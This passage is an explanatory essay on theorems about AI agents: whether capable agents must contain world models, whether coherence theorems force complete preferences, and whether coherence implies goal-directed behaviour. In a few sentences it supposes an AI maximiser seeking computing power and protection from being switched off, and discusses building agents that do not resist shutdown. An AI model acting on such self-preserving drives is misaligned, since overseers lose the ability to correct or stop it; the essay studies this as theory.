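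With m attempts and a success probability p, the expected number of successes is mp and the standard deviation is √(mp(1 − p)), as with coin tosses. Richens and colleagues show that the switch always comes within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of mp. Dividing by m turns this into an error in the estimated probability. Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for getting into position and acting and one for the outcome, and the first movement adds another, so m attempts need a depth of n = 2m + 1. The result is the bound in the theorem, which holds for n > 1:

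|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here Pₛₛ′(a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and P̂ₛₛ′(a) is the observer's estimate of it.

### The rate

The table gives the bound for a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, alongside the relative fluctuation in the same number of coin tosses.

| Goal depth, or number of tosses | Bound on the error | Relative fluctuation, 1/√N |
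|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.032 |

At depth 10, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.75, while at depth 1,000 it must lie between 0.476 and 0.524. A hundredfold increase in depth cuts the error bound about tenfold. The proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses follows the same pattern, because both depend on how much the number of successes varies across independent trials. For small δ and large n, the paper gives a sharper rate, in which one part of the error is proportional to δ/√n and another to 1/n. For a perfect agent, δ is zero, so the error shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate for coin tosses.

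The theorem thus comes much closer to meeting the four requirements for a limit law than the arguments for coherence and instrumental convergence do. Its limiting quantity can be counted, its rate is proved, and it applies to agents of any internal design. It also covers poor agents, though one with a failure rate of 0.9 needs about nine times the depth to give the same guarantee as one with a failure rate of 0.1.

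Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 1,000 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015. That is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may never have learned that the transition can happen.

Approaching the limit also differs from the case in physics, because an agent has to improve to keep the same failure rate on deeper goals, whereas a gas only needs more molecules of the same kind. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Compounding suggests why the problem is more general. An agent with 99 per cent of the best possible chance of success on each of 69 independent tasks has less than half the best possible chance of completing all of them.

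The guarantee therefore tightens from each agent to a better one, but not for a single imperfect agent tested on longer and longer goals. The theorem also doesn't predict that better agents will arrive. Richens and colleagues point out that if nobody can learn an accurate model of a domain, no agent can have a low failure rate on long goals there.

Lu and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for guarantees over all goals, and require competence only on goals that test one transition. This criticism applies to the theorem as stated more than to its proof, which needs about n goals for each transition and not every goal of depth n. For δ below 0.5, their own bound on the error is

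1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.088 at depth 10, 0.037 at depth 100 and 0.032 at depth 1,000. It is better than the original bound at depths 10 and 100 but worse at 1,000, because the second term doesn't shrink as n grows. Their method of certifying a transition also requires the transition's true probability, so it can check what an agent knows about a familiar environment but can't be used to learn how an unfamiliar one works.

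### Agents that fail badly on some goals

Real agents may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few, in which case the original theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of training, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities. The table gives the mean error for three of the eleven amounts.

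| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error at every depth, but asking questions deeper than 100 hardly reduced it further. The remaining error probably arose because the agents themselves had not learned the environment precisely. In 10,000 steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action comes up 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a standard error of 0.04.

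The experiment also measured capability directly, as the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth, as in the theorem. All the agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one. It does show that an observer can recover a model from choices alone, because the recovery method had no access to the agents' models.

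*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires only a low average failure rate and also covers agents that choose at random. Its bound on the average error includes a term that is larger than the average failure rate and that greater depth doesn't remove. The stiff door shows that such an error can persist. Suppose the robot acts as if the probability of opening the door were 0.4, when it is 0.3. With many pushes, it will choose the wrong branch for about a tenth of the values of k and fail on nearly all of those goals. Its average failure rate is then about 0.1, and the observer's estimate stays wrong by 0.1 however many pushes the goals require. The original theorem excludes this robot at large depths because it limits the failure rate on every goal. When only the average is limited, the estimate is sure to converge on the truth only if the average failure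 rate also falls to zero.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents that care only about the next state. Even if such an agent is perfect at every one-step goal, its choices do not narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability. The best guarantee for an estimate based on those choices is an error of at most 1, which any guess between 0 and 1 would meet.

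Perfect performance on one-step goals provably gives no guarantee. For each set of target states, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead there. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether the chance of reaching the target is 0.1 or 0.9. The guarantee depends on how well the agent performs on long goals, where even mediocre performance gives a good guarantee.

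### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate on every goal is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half may know nothing about the door, because a robot that tosses a fair coin to decide which arm to raise always has at least half the best possible chance of success. When the failure rate is below one half, the error still falls as 1/√n.

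Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original goals list every acceptable order of successes and failures, which comes to 1,024 sequences over the two branches for ten pushes. An observer can instead ask the agent to choose between one run of successes and one run of failures, and vary the lengths of the runs. For agents that don't choose at random, the error then shrinks as log n/n.

A further extension covers environments in which the agent can't see the true state, but it relies on the goals having no deadline. This lets an agent do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then acting at random until it has made all the attempts. It may achieve the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized. It can also fail if the goals concern the agent's observations rather than the true states. For example, if all states look identical,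 a perfect agent doesn't need to know how they lead to one another.

Nayebi takes a different approach to hidden states by asking what an agent's memory must distinguish. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions, and the agent's goals test those predictions, an agent that does well must remember the two histories differently. It doesn't have to distinguish anything that its goals never test.

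### Knowledge without aims

Savage's theorem also lets an observer infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, but those beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign a utility function and a model of the world even to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the actual environment, so the probabilities an observer infers must be close to the true ones.

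However, the theorem assumes that an observer names a goal and the agent pursues it. It therefore doesn't predict which goals an AI will have after training, whether those goals fit one utility function, or whether the AI will seek resources without being asked. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes part of this assumption and examines what an agent's memory must contain when nobody tells it which task it faces.

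The agent must also be good at many goals, because a more capable specialist need not have a more complete world model. Omohundro's chess robot has only one goal, and could play perfectly while knowing little about anything that doesn't affect its games. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies such agents, which are optimal for a single reward function. Their behaviour doesn't contain full information about the environment, so the paper measures how much it contains.

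Finally, the theorem shows that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, but not that the agent uses them to plan. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes a much stronger result, connected with a prize Thomas Kwa has offered. It would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states has "an internal world-model and search process", with a probability that approaches 1 as model size or optimisation power grows. Richens and colleagues instead assume competence on many goals, and their proof doesn't establish a search process.

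## What the coherence theorems prove

Arbital's argument for coherence concerns an agent's own preferences, unlike the theorem about world models. Its first step is that incoherent choices sometimes leave an agent worse off by its own standards, which many writers on AI treat as a mathematical result. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives the general form: if no consistent ordering of outcomes fits an agent's behaviour, "the agent must be executing dominated strategies". A strategy is dominated if some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

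In 2023 Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes this. He compared the assumptions of the results people usually cite with their conclusions.

| Result | Assumptions | Conclusion | Involves losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, with probabilities given | The agent's preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function | No |
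| Savage's theorem | A longer list, including completeness and transitivity | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences | No |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | If its beliefs break the laws of probability, some set of bets guarantees it a loss | Yes, but only through its beliefs |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A utility for every result | An undominated policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Yes |
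| Gustafsson's money-pump arguments | Principles of rational choice over time | Rational agents satisfy the axioms | Yes |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage imply that no utility function represents an agent with incomplete preferences. They involve no trades or losses, so they don't imply that incompleteness ever leaves the agent worse off. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain beliefs, and an agent with consistent beliefs could still have preferences that fit no utility function.

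The theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald comes closest to the stronger claim. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing an action given what one observes, by how well they do in each possible state of the world. For example, someone going out might assign these utilities:

| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Take a newspaper to hold overhead | 2 | 7 |

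Tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing gives an average of 4 in rain and 8 in dry weather, which beats the newspaper in both, although neither policy does so alone. The newspaper is also never the best choice, because taking nothing is best when the probability of rain is below one third and the umbrella is best when it is above. Wald's theorem generalises this. With finitely many states, observations and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance.

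The theorem derives the probabilities but assumes the utilities in the table. Those utilities already rank every pair of results, so the theorem assumes completeness and can't be used to prove it. Replacing the coin toss with its average also assumes that the agent treats known chances as expected utility theory requires.

Gustafsson's arguments do connect preferences to losses. They aren't theorems in the same sense, because they depend on principles of rational choice that a critic can reject. He also aims to show what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI needs a prediction of what advanced systems will do. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they depend on the case for it.

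Thornley traces the stronger claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which tried to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. Omohundro didn't consider completeness, so he assumed that an agent without cycles in its preferences could rank all its options.

### Options that an agent cannot rank

A person can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. The test is whether a small improvement to one option would make the person prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out. The person may still have to choose, and may do so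 arbitrarily, but that isn't evidence of indifference.

The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A) and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If a gap means equal utility, then u(A+) = u(B) = u(A), which contradicts the preference for A+ over A. If B's utility differs from that of A+ or A, the function implies a preference between them that the agent doesn't have.

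Suppose the agent holds A+ and knows that a trader will offer B for it, and then A for B. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may make both. It then has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both. Gustafsson discusses a money pump of this form, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In the cyclic money pump, the agent prefers to make every trade, whereas here it only lacks a preference against them.

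Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up A+ for B will then refuse A, which is worse than A+, and keep B, which it doesn't consider worse than A+. If it hasn't turned down A+, it may choose either A or B. The rule prevents the loss without requiring the agent to fill the gap in its preferences.

He also proves that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the coming offers and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. The rule could force the agent to act against its preferences only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse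 than X by transitivity, so the agent would not have turned down X.

A reader found a case in which following the rule as originally worded is a mistake. An agent might turn down X for a gamble that looks better, lose, and then be offered something slightly worse than X but much better than what it now has. It should accept, but the rule forbids it. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since turning down X.

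Gustafsson has a more elaborate money pump that does compel every step. It relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, which says that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent. Once A+ is gone, then, taking A instead of B is not irrational. The mistake must be giving up A+ at the start, and Gustafsson builds his pump on the requirement that a rational agent avoid doing so. Thornley points out that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have passed up. An agent that remembers its past choices and wants to avoid losses has an obvious reason not to ignore them.

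Sticking to a plan can also protect an agent with cyclic preferences, but at some point that agent must take an option it likes less than another still on offer. An agent with gaps in its preferences never has to do this, because it only needs the plan to choose between options when it prefers neither.

### Petersen's formal version

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen gives formal conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences never follows a sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off. He distinguishes two standards, the second harder to satisfy than the first. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

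His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent picks a plan that is acceptable by its current preferences and isn't worse than any plan that was open to it earlier. The results hold for decision trees of any size, not just the simple example with the egg and the album.

In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) proposed a choice rule called Strong Maximality and argued that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. He proved that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever the agent finds each option in a chain at least as good as the next, it doesn't strictly prefer the last to the first. Cyclic preferences fail this condition, while incomplete preferences can satisfy it.

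Rules of this kind can narrow an agent's choices over time, which alignment researchers call trammelling. For example, after giving up A+ for B, the agent has to act as if it preferred B to A. Thornley accepted that an agent with varied enough past choices must act as if its preferences were complete, but thought an agent might take very long to reach that point or never reach it. A critic in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that Petersen's rule moves all the trammelling to the first step, when the agent picks its plan.

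### A dispute about the name

Several readers objected to Thornley's title, saying that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is clearly about a kind of coherence and that "coherence theorem" was only ever a loose label for results that derive a property of an agent from principles it follows. One reader compared the title to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems because some voting systems don't meet the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley answered that people may use the label as they like, but that on any definition, the premise of the argument about AI either is false or doesn't support the conclusion.

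The readers have a fair point about the label, but it doesn't repair the argument. One of them tried to supply the missing theorem, but the attempt wrongly assumes that an agent will accept any swap between goods it can't compare. A trader would exploit cycles in the usual way and swap incomparable goods in whichever direction completes a cycle. Wald's theorem would then complete the proof. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule refuses the swap that would complete the loss.

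Another reader asked for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and useful system with incomplete preferences. Others suggested a system for which a complete ranking would take too much computation, one that imitates human values, and one that does nothing in situations unlike its training. Nobody in the exchange showed that developers are likely to build such systems.

### A theorem about final states

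John Wentworth and David Lorell responded with a small theorem that does not involve traders. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, and utility depends only on the state at some final time. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only if every final state has the same utility.

If a robot can move from any room to any other at each step but always stays where it is, its policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. A robot that starts in the kitchen stays there although it could go to the hall, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall. By the same reasoning, the hall must be at least as good as the kitchen, and so on for every pair of rooms.

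The general proof works backwards from the final time T. The value of a state s at time t is the value of the best state the agent can reach from it:

Vₜ(s) = max Vₜ₊₁(s′), over all states s′ reachable from s in one step.

If the agent could reach both x and y on two occasions, and went to x on one and y on the other, its policy can be optimal only if x and y have equal value. The final states they lead to must then have equal utility. The theorem applies to policies for which such equalities link all the final states. It extends to nearly optimal policies, for which the equalities may be off by small amounts.

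Wentworth and Lorell say that the theorem is a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. If the agent doesn't know which state it is in, the proof no longer works. The theorem must also restrict utility to final states, because if utility could depend on earlier steps, any policy would be optimal for a utility function that rewarded whatever the agent did.

The theorem can be applied to the egg and the album. Suppose the agent chooses as follows in four situations:

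| Situation | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A+ or B | A+ |
| 2 | A+ or B | B |
| 3 | A or B | A |
| 4 | A or B | B |

Situations 1 and 2 require A+ and B to have the same utility, and situations 3 and 4 require the same of A and B. The choices are therefore optimal only if the extra dollar is worth nothing. Yet the agent never passed up something it preferred. The theorem shows that no informative utility function fits the choices, but not that the choices caused a loss.

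The agent does lose something if it has to settle its policy before it knows which situation will arise. Suppose situations 2 and 3 are equally likely and the others don't occur. The agent's policy gives it an even chance of B or A. If it reversed both choices, it would have an even chance of A+ or B. It would be just as likely to get the album, and when it got the egg, it would also get the dollar.

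Whether the agent should mind depends on how it compares gambles. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson describe two principles that disagree here. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes, so the agent must prefer the reversed policy. Statewise Maximality doesn't require an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the other is guaranteed not to give an outcome the agent considers worse. The original policy meets this condition because the agent doesn't consider B worse than A+ in situation 2, or A worse than B in situation 3.

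### The pizza contract

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) had already used the overall chances of each outcome to argue for completing preferences. In its example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. Both rank sausage first and cheese last, but they disagree about anchovy.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
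| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two, as with the album and the two versions of the egg. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair can therefore fail to trade mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both would welcome the result.

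They could agree to give up these vetoes some of the time. Suppose that over many evenings they expect 10 offers of anchovy when they have mushroom, and 30 offers of pepperoni when they have anchovy. If John always gives way and David gives way with a probability of one third, they expect to gain 10 anchovy pizzas and lose 10. They expect to end up with 10 fewer mushroom pizzas and 10 more pepperoni pizzas, so each gains 10 units of utility on average.

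Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps like these has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and that only a utility maximiser has no further improvement to make. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier. The two present their case as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and list several assumptions. For example, John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and the argument becomes more complicated if they accept a worse pizza to trade it for a better one later.

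In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the agent gains from a commitment because of its veto rule, not because of the gaps in its preferences. Under that rule, it trades only when it strictly prefers the new option, so it refuses to swap A for B even if it could then swap B for A+. He proposed another rule, Caprice, under which an agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that follows Caprice and foresees both offers won't end up with A, so it has nothing to gain from a commitment.

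If the agent doesn't foresee the second offer, it never learns that it missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A designer or a training process might still change them, and Wentworth and Lorell allow for this. Thornley answers that designers could instead leave the gaps in place. He hoped to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

Wentworth objected that a real agent can plan ahead even when it doesn't know which offers it will get. Thornley extended his rule to cover this. Suppose an agent that swaps A for B has a 50 per cent chance of later being offered A+, which it would accept. Its choice is then between A for certain and an even gamble between A+ and B. It may have no preference between these, and if so it can choose either without following a dominated strategy.

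Another reader argued that the gamble must be better, since neither of its outcomes is worse than A and one is preferred. But this principle would lead to a cycle. Let a plus or a minus stand for a dollar added or removed, too little to give the agent a preference between egg and album. The principle would make the agent prefer B to an even gamble between B− and A+, and prefer that gamble to A. It would also make the agent prefer A to an even gamble between A− and B+, and prefer that gamble to B. So an agent that wants to avoid cycles can't always follow this principle.

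Thornley acknowledged a weakness in his defence. If an agent with no preference between A and B came to prefer A, it would choose A, and its present preferences give it no reason to object to that change. It may therefore have no incentive either to complete its preferences or to keep them incomplete.

### Planning further ahead

The case for a commitment gets weaker as an agent gets better at planning. In the pizza example, John and David think about future offers when they make their contract but ignore them when they trade. If they also planned ahead when they traded, they could get the same gain without a contract.

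But good planning also makes the agent's choices fit a utility function more closely, for the reason behind Wald's theorem. Suppose a finite set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, so that it prefers one gamble to another only if none of the functions ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. In the egg and album example, some of these functions favour the egg and others the album. The mathematics of Wald's theorem still applies if we replace his states of the world with utility functions. When an agent can choose at random among finitely many plans, any plan that it doesn't consider worse than another maximises the expected value of some weighted average of its utility functions, and that average is itself a utility function.

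For example, if situations 2 and 3 are equally likely, the agent has four plans that don't involve randomisation. It should reject only the plan that takes B in situation 2 and A in situation 3. Each of the other three fits a complete ranking.

| Choice in situation 2 | Choice in situation 3 | A ranking that fits, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | A | A+, A, B |
| A+ | B | A+, B, A |
| B | B | B, A+, A |

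A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* suggested that such an agent behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before each game and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this sounded right and pointed to a published theorem that roughly matches it.

The reply in *Why Not Subagents?* gets somewhat stronger with capability, if capability includes planning over a longer future. The more of its choices an agent covers with one plan, the more of them have to fit the same utility function. This requires the agent to assign probabilities to its opportunities, to respect Stochastic Dominance and to have enough computing power to compare whole plans. If an opportunity arises that the plan didn't cover, the gaps in the agent's preferences can affect its choices again. Its preferences also don't determine which of the possible utility functions its plan will fit.

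The argument gives no rate at which choices should become more consistent, and greater intelligence doesn't necessarily lead to longer plans. It also concerns only what planning would achieve, so it doesn't establish that real systems are under pressure to avoid losses.

### Avoiding sure losses without a single utility function

An agent that merely avoids sure losses still has good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, since it can escape the cyclic money pump only by choosing against its own preferences. The case for full transitivity is weaker. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. It must choose X or Z, and if it takes Z, it can pay a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X. It foresees that it would make both trades and end up with X minus two pennies, so it takes X at the start.

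The agent would pay a penny to take X at once, although it might have taken Z if nobody had offered the later trades. In effect, it spends money to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent never ends up with anything worse than another option it had.

If an agent satisfies the other axioms but not completeness, a set of utility functions can replace the single one. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. The remaining axioms produce a convex set of expected utilities, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also in the set. The utilities can depend on the state of the world as well as on the prize.

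An observer who knew the whole set could predict the agent's choice whenever every member of the set favoured the same option. After seeing the agent give up the egg and the dollar for the album, the observer could also predict that the agent wouldn't then swap the album for the egg alone. But the observer could not have predicted whether the agent would choose the egg or the album at first.

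## Whether coherence implies pursuing goals

An AI whose preferences had no gaps or cycles might still not pursue any goal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. If so, an observer can't tell whether a system is goal-directed just from knowing that it maximises a utility function. A goal-directed system chooses actions because they bring about particular outcomes, and it keeps doing so as circumstances change.

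### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's argument starts from a policy that specifies what an agent does after every possible history, where a history is the full sequence of states and actions so far. We can then define a utility function over complete histories:

U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy specifies, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy is certain to get a utility of 1, which is the maximum. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever the policy is and however random the environment is.

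One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it twitches once a second, and its joints will seize up after 100 seconds unless it presses a button that oils them. It never presses the button. U is 1 for the history in which the robot twitches 100 times and seizes up, and 0 for any history in which it presses the button. The robot maximises U, although it does nothing to keep itself twitching. A robot that maximised its number of twitches would press the button, and might then protect its power supply.

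Shah's original version gave one unit of utility for each action that matched the policy. A co-author of an earlier paper that used the same construction pointed out that an agent could gain by departing from the policy once. If the oil keeps the joints working for 1,000 seconds, the robot loses one unit by pressing the button but gains 900 later. Judging the whole history at once avoids this problem. Shah replied that he had assumed an agent that never stops, for which either version works.

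Money pumps don't refute the construction. If utility can depend on whole histories, an agent with cyclic preferences that pays three dollars to end up where it started may rank the history with three trades above the one with none, and so have lost nothing by its own standards. Redescribing the outcomes likewise makes the usual answers to Allais's puzzle consistent with maximizing expected utility.

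So without limits on what utility may depend on, coherence rules out no behaviour. A rock maximises some utility function just as a superintelligence does. Greater capability can't make the prediction that systems will be coherent more reliable, because no system could violate it. Arbital's argument that optimisation removes incoherence also applies only if some behaviour counts as incoherent.

Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, and agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent robot that only twitches. Theorems about preferences can't establish either claim, because both are about what people will build. He also pointed out that Omohundro's argument for instrumental drives assumes systems already have goals and try to achieve them.

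### Restricting utility to states or outcomes

According to a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, the usual reply to Shah is that a utility function that merely copies a system's behaviour is unnatural, so we should limit what utility may depend on. In the theorem, utility depends only on the final state.

Suppose a robot spends a minute next to a lamp, and only the lamp's final state matters. If the robot twitches without ever touching the switch, its behaviour is optimal only if light and darkness are equally good, as with the robot that never changed rooms. The twitching still maximises a function that gives every state the same value, so we have to exclude that function as well.

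One reader of the theorem noticed that the restriction also fails if the final state contains a record of the past. If a camera films the robot, for example, a utility function can reward final states in which the film shows the right twitches. In classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of all the particles in a closed system determine its whole past, so a utility function over exact physical states could reward any history.

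Another commenter proposed counting only broad outcomes that some optimisation process in our world might plausibly care about. No such process is likely to care about an exact pattern of twitches, so any outcome that counts and is compatible with one pattern is also compatible with others. A utility function over these outcomes therefore cannot single out the robot's pattern. This closes the loophole, but it relies on knowing what people, animals and machines tend to care about.

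Utility over states can also be too narrow to capture some goals. Someone who wants to climb a mountain wouldn't be satisfied with a helicopter ride that led to the same final state. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo compared utility over states with utility over whole trajectories of the world, and concluded that Shah was broadly right. He later added that he was no longer confident these two definitions were useful.

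The restricted version gets its content from the assumption that the AI cares about how things turn out. In a later reply to Shah, Yudkowsky argued that training justifies this assumption. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns high scores, and those scores usually depend on later results. It therefore penalises strategies that run in circles, and he expects it to eliminate any preference for doing so. Another commenter accepted the argument as valid but noted that it adds a separate premise about how developers train AI.

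The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers with a pretend stock market. They don't care about ending with lots of fake money but love to make the prices show funny numbers such as 666, so they would pass up obvious profits. Greater skill might only make them better at producing funny numbers, so capability alone doesn't turn a preference about what happens along the way into a preference about the result.

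### Observing what a system would have done

A critic of Shah's argument suggested looking at what a system would do in other situations, not just at what it did once. People can often test this for software by running copies of it. The table shows when this makes a difference in a world without chance.

| What utility may depend on | One observed run | Behaviour from every starting point |
|---|---|---|
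| The whole history | Any behaviour fits | Any behaviour fits |
| The final state only | Any behaviour fits | Some behaviour fits only if all final states are equally good |

If utility can depend on the whole history, more observations can't rule out that the agent is maximising some utility function, because Shah's function already covers every history the agent could encounter. If utility depends only on the final state, some utility function still fits any single run, because we can rank the state it ended in above all others. For example, an observer who sees the robot leave one lamp on can say that it likes light. This explanation fails only once the observer sees it leave another lamp off.

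Shah agreed that assuming a system maximises utility lets us predict its behaviour if we know how it behaves in other situations. As the table shows, we also need to decide which outcomes count as the same. Shah doubted that knowing a system's past behaviour could save the general argument, since someone who knows only that a future AI will be intelligent can't run copies of it to see how it behaves.

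The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. A biologist supplies the missing assumptions by deciding that energy is a resource and that the bacterium has no preference about how it uses that energy. Wentworth's proposed tests on bacterial metabolism depend on similar assumptions. Shah accepted that such assumptions are often easy to make for a particular system, and that coherence theorems then have substantial implications for it. But the resulting prediction is about that system, not about every advanced AI.

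### Simple utility functions

Ronny Fernandez thought Shah's argument was sound but missed an important connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser.

"Best" could mean easiest for a particular observer. Someone could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but would usually do better to ask what they would play if they were trying to win. Fernandez's other meaning is the shortest computer program that makes the prediction. For the twitching robot, this program might just print "twitch" over and over. A program that treated the robot as a maximiser would need a model of the world, a way of comparing actions, and a utility function. Shah's function contains the whole policy, so the length of this program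 would be roughly

policy + world model + planner.

It would be longer than the simple program and predict nothing more. For a strong chess engine, a description as a maximiser is much shorter than a list of its moves, which would need an entry for each of more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions. A short program could contain the rules, a search procedure and the aim of checkmate. That program would predict the engine's moves only approximately, and could take an impractically long time to run.

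The choice of programming language can change the comparison by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another through a translator. That amount may still decide the comparison for a simple system, since both programs may be shorter than the translator. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so an observer can't rule out a shorter explanation.

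Shah answered that if people use the proposal to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to harmless systems. For many people without technical knowledge, the best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the version that depends on the observer, but it is weaker against the version based on program length, because treating a laptop as a maximiser doesn't shorten a program that predicts its behaviour. Another reader raised the more practical objection that checking whether a system is best modelled as a maximiser would require calculating what it does, and we could then see directly whether it deceives people.

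Fernandez's proposal explains why the twitching robot seems harmless even though it maximises a utility function. If a planner had the same function as its goal, written out as an extremely specific description of how the world should go, it would have reason to seek computing power, an accurate model of its surroundings, and protection from being switched off. The robot has no such reasons, because it doesn't use the function to choose its actions.

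The new assumption is that a *simple* utility function explains an advanced AI's behaviour. Physical limits give this some support. An agent that makes 300 yes-or-no observations could encounter 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, sequences. A table with a separate action for each would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so anything people can build must follow a shorter rule. But that rule may be a simple policy that doesn't pursue anything, such as a random number generator connected to motors. Fernandez expected that the best model of most systems more intelligent than the observer would be a maximiser or something close to one, but he left the argument for another time.

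### What happens inside the system

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues that coherence pushes systems with weak goals towards stronger ones. In a comment on the paper, Ngo wrote that he thought nobody had explained what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, and that the debate needed this more basic step before a better argument for coherence. If we define utility by behaviour, every agent has a utility function. Defining coherence by the agent's real preferences doesn't help if we can identify those preferences only from its behaviour.

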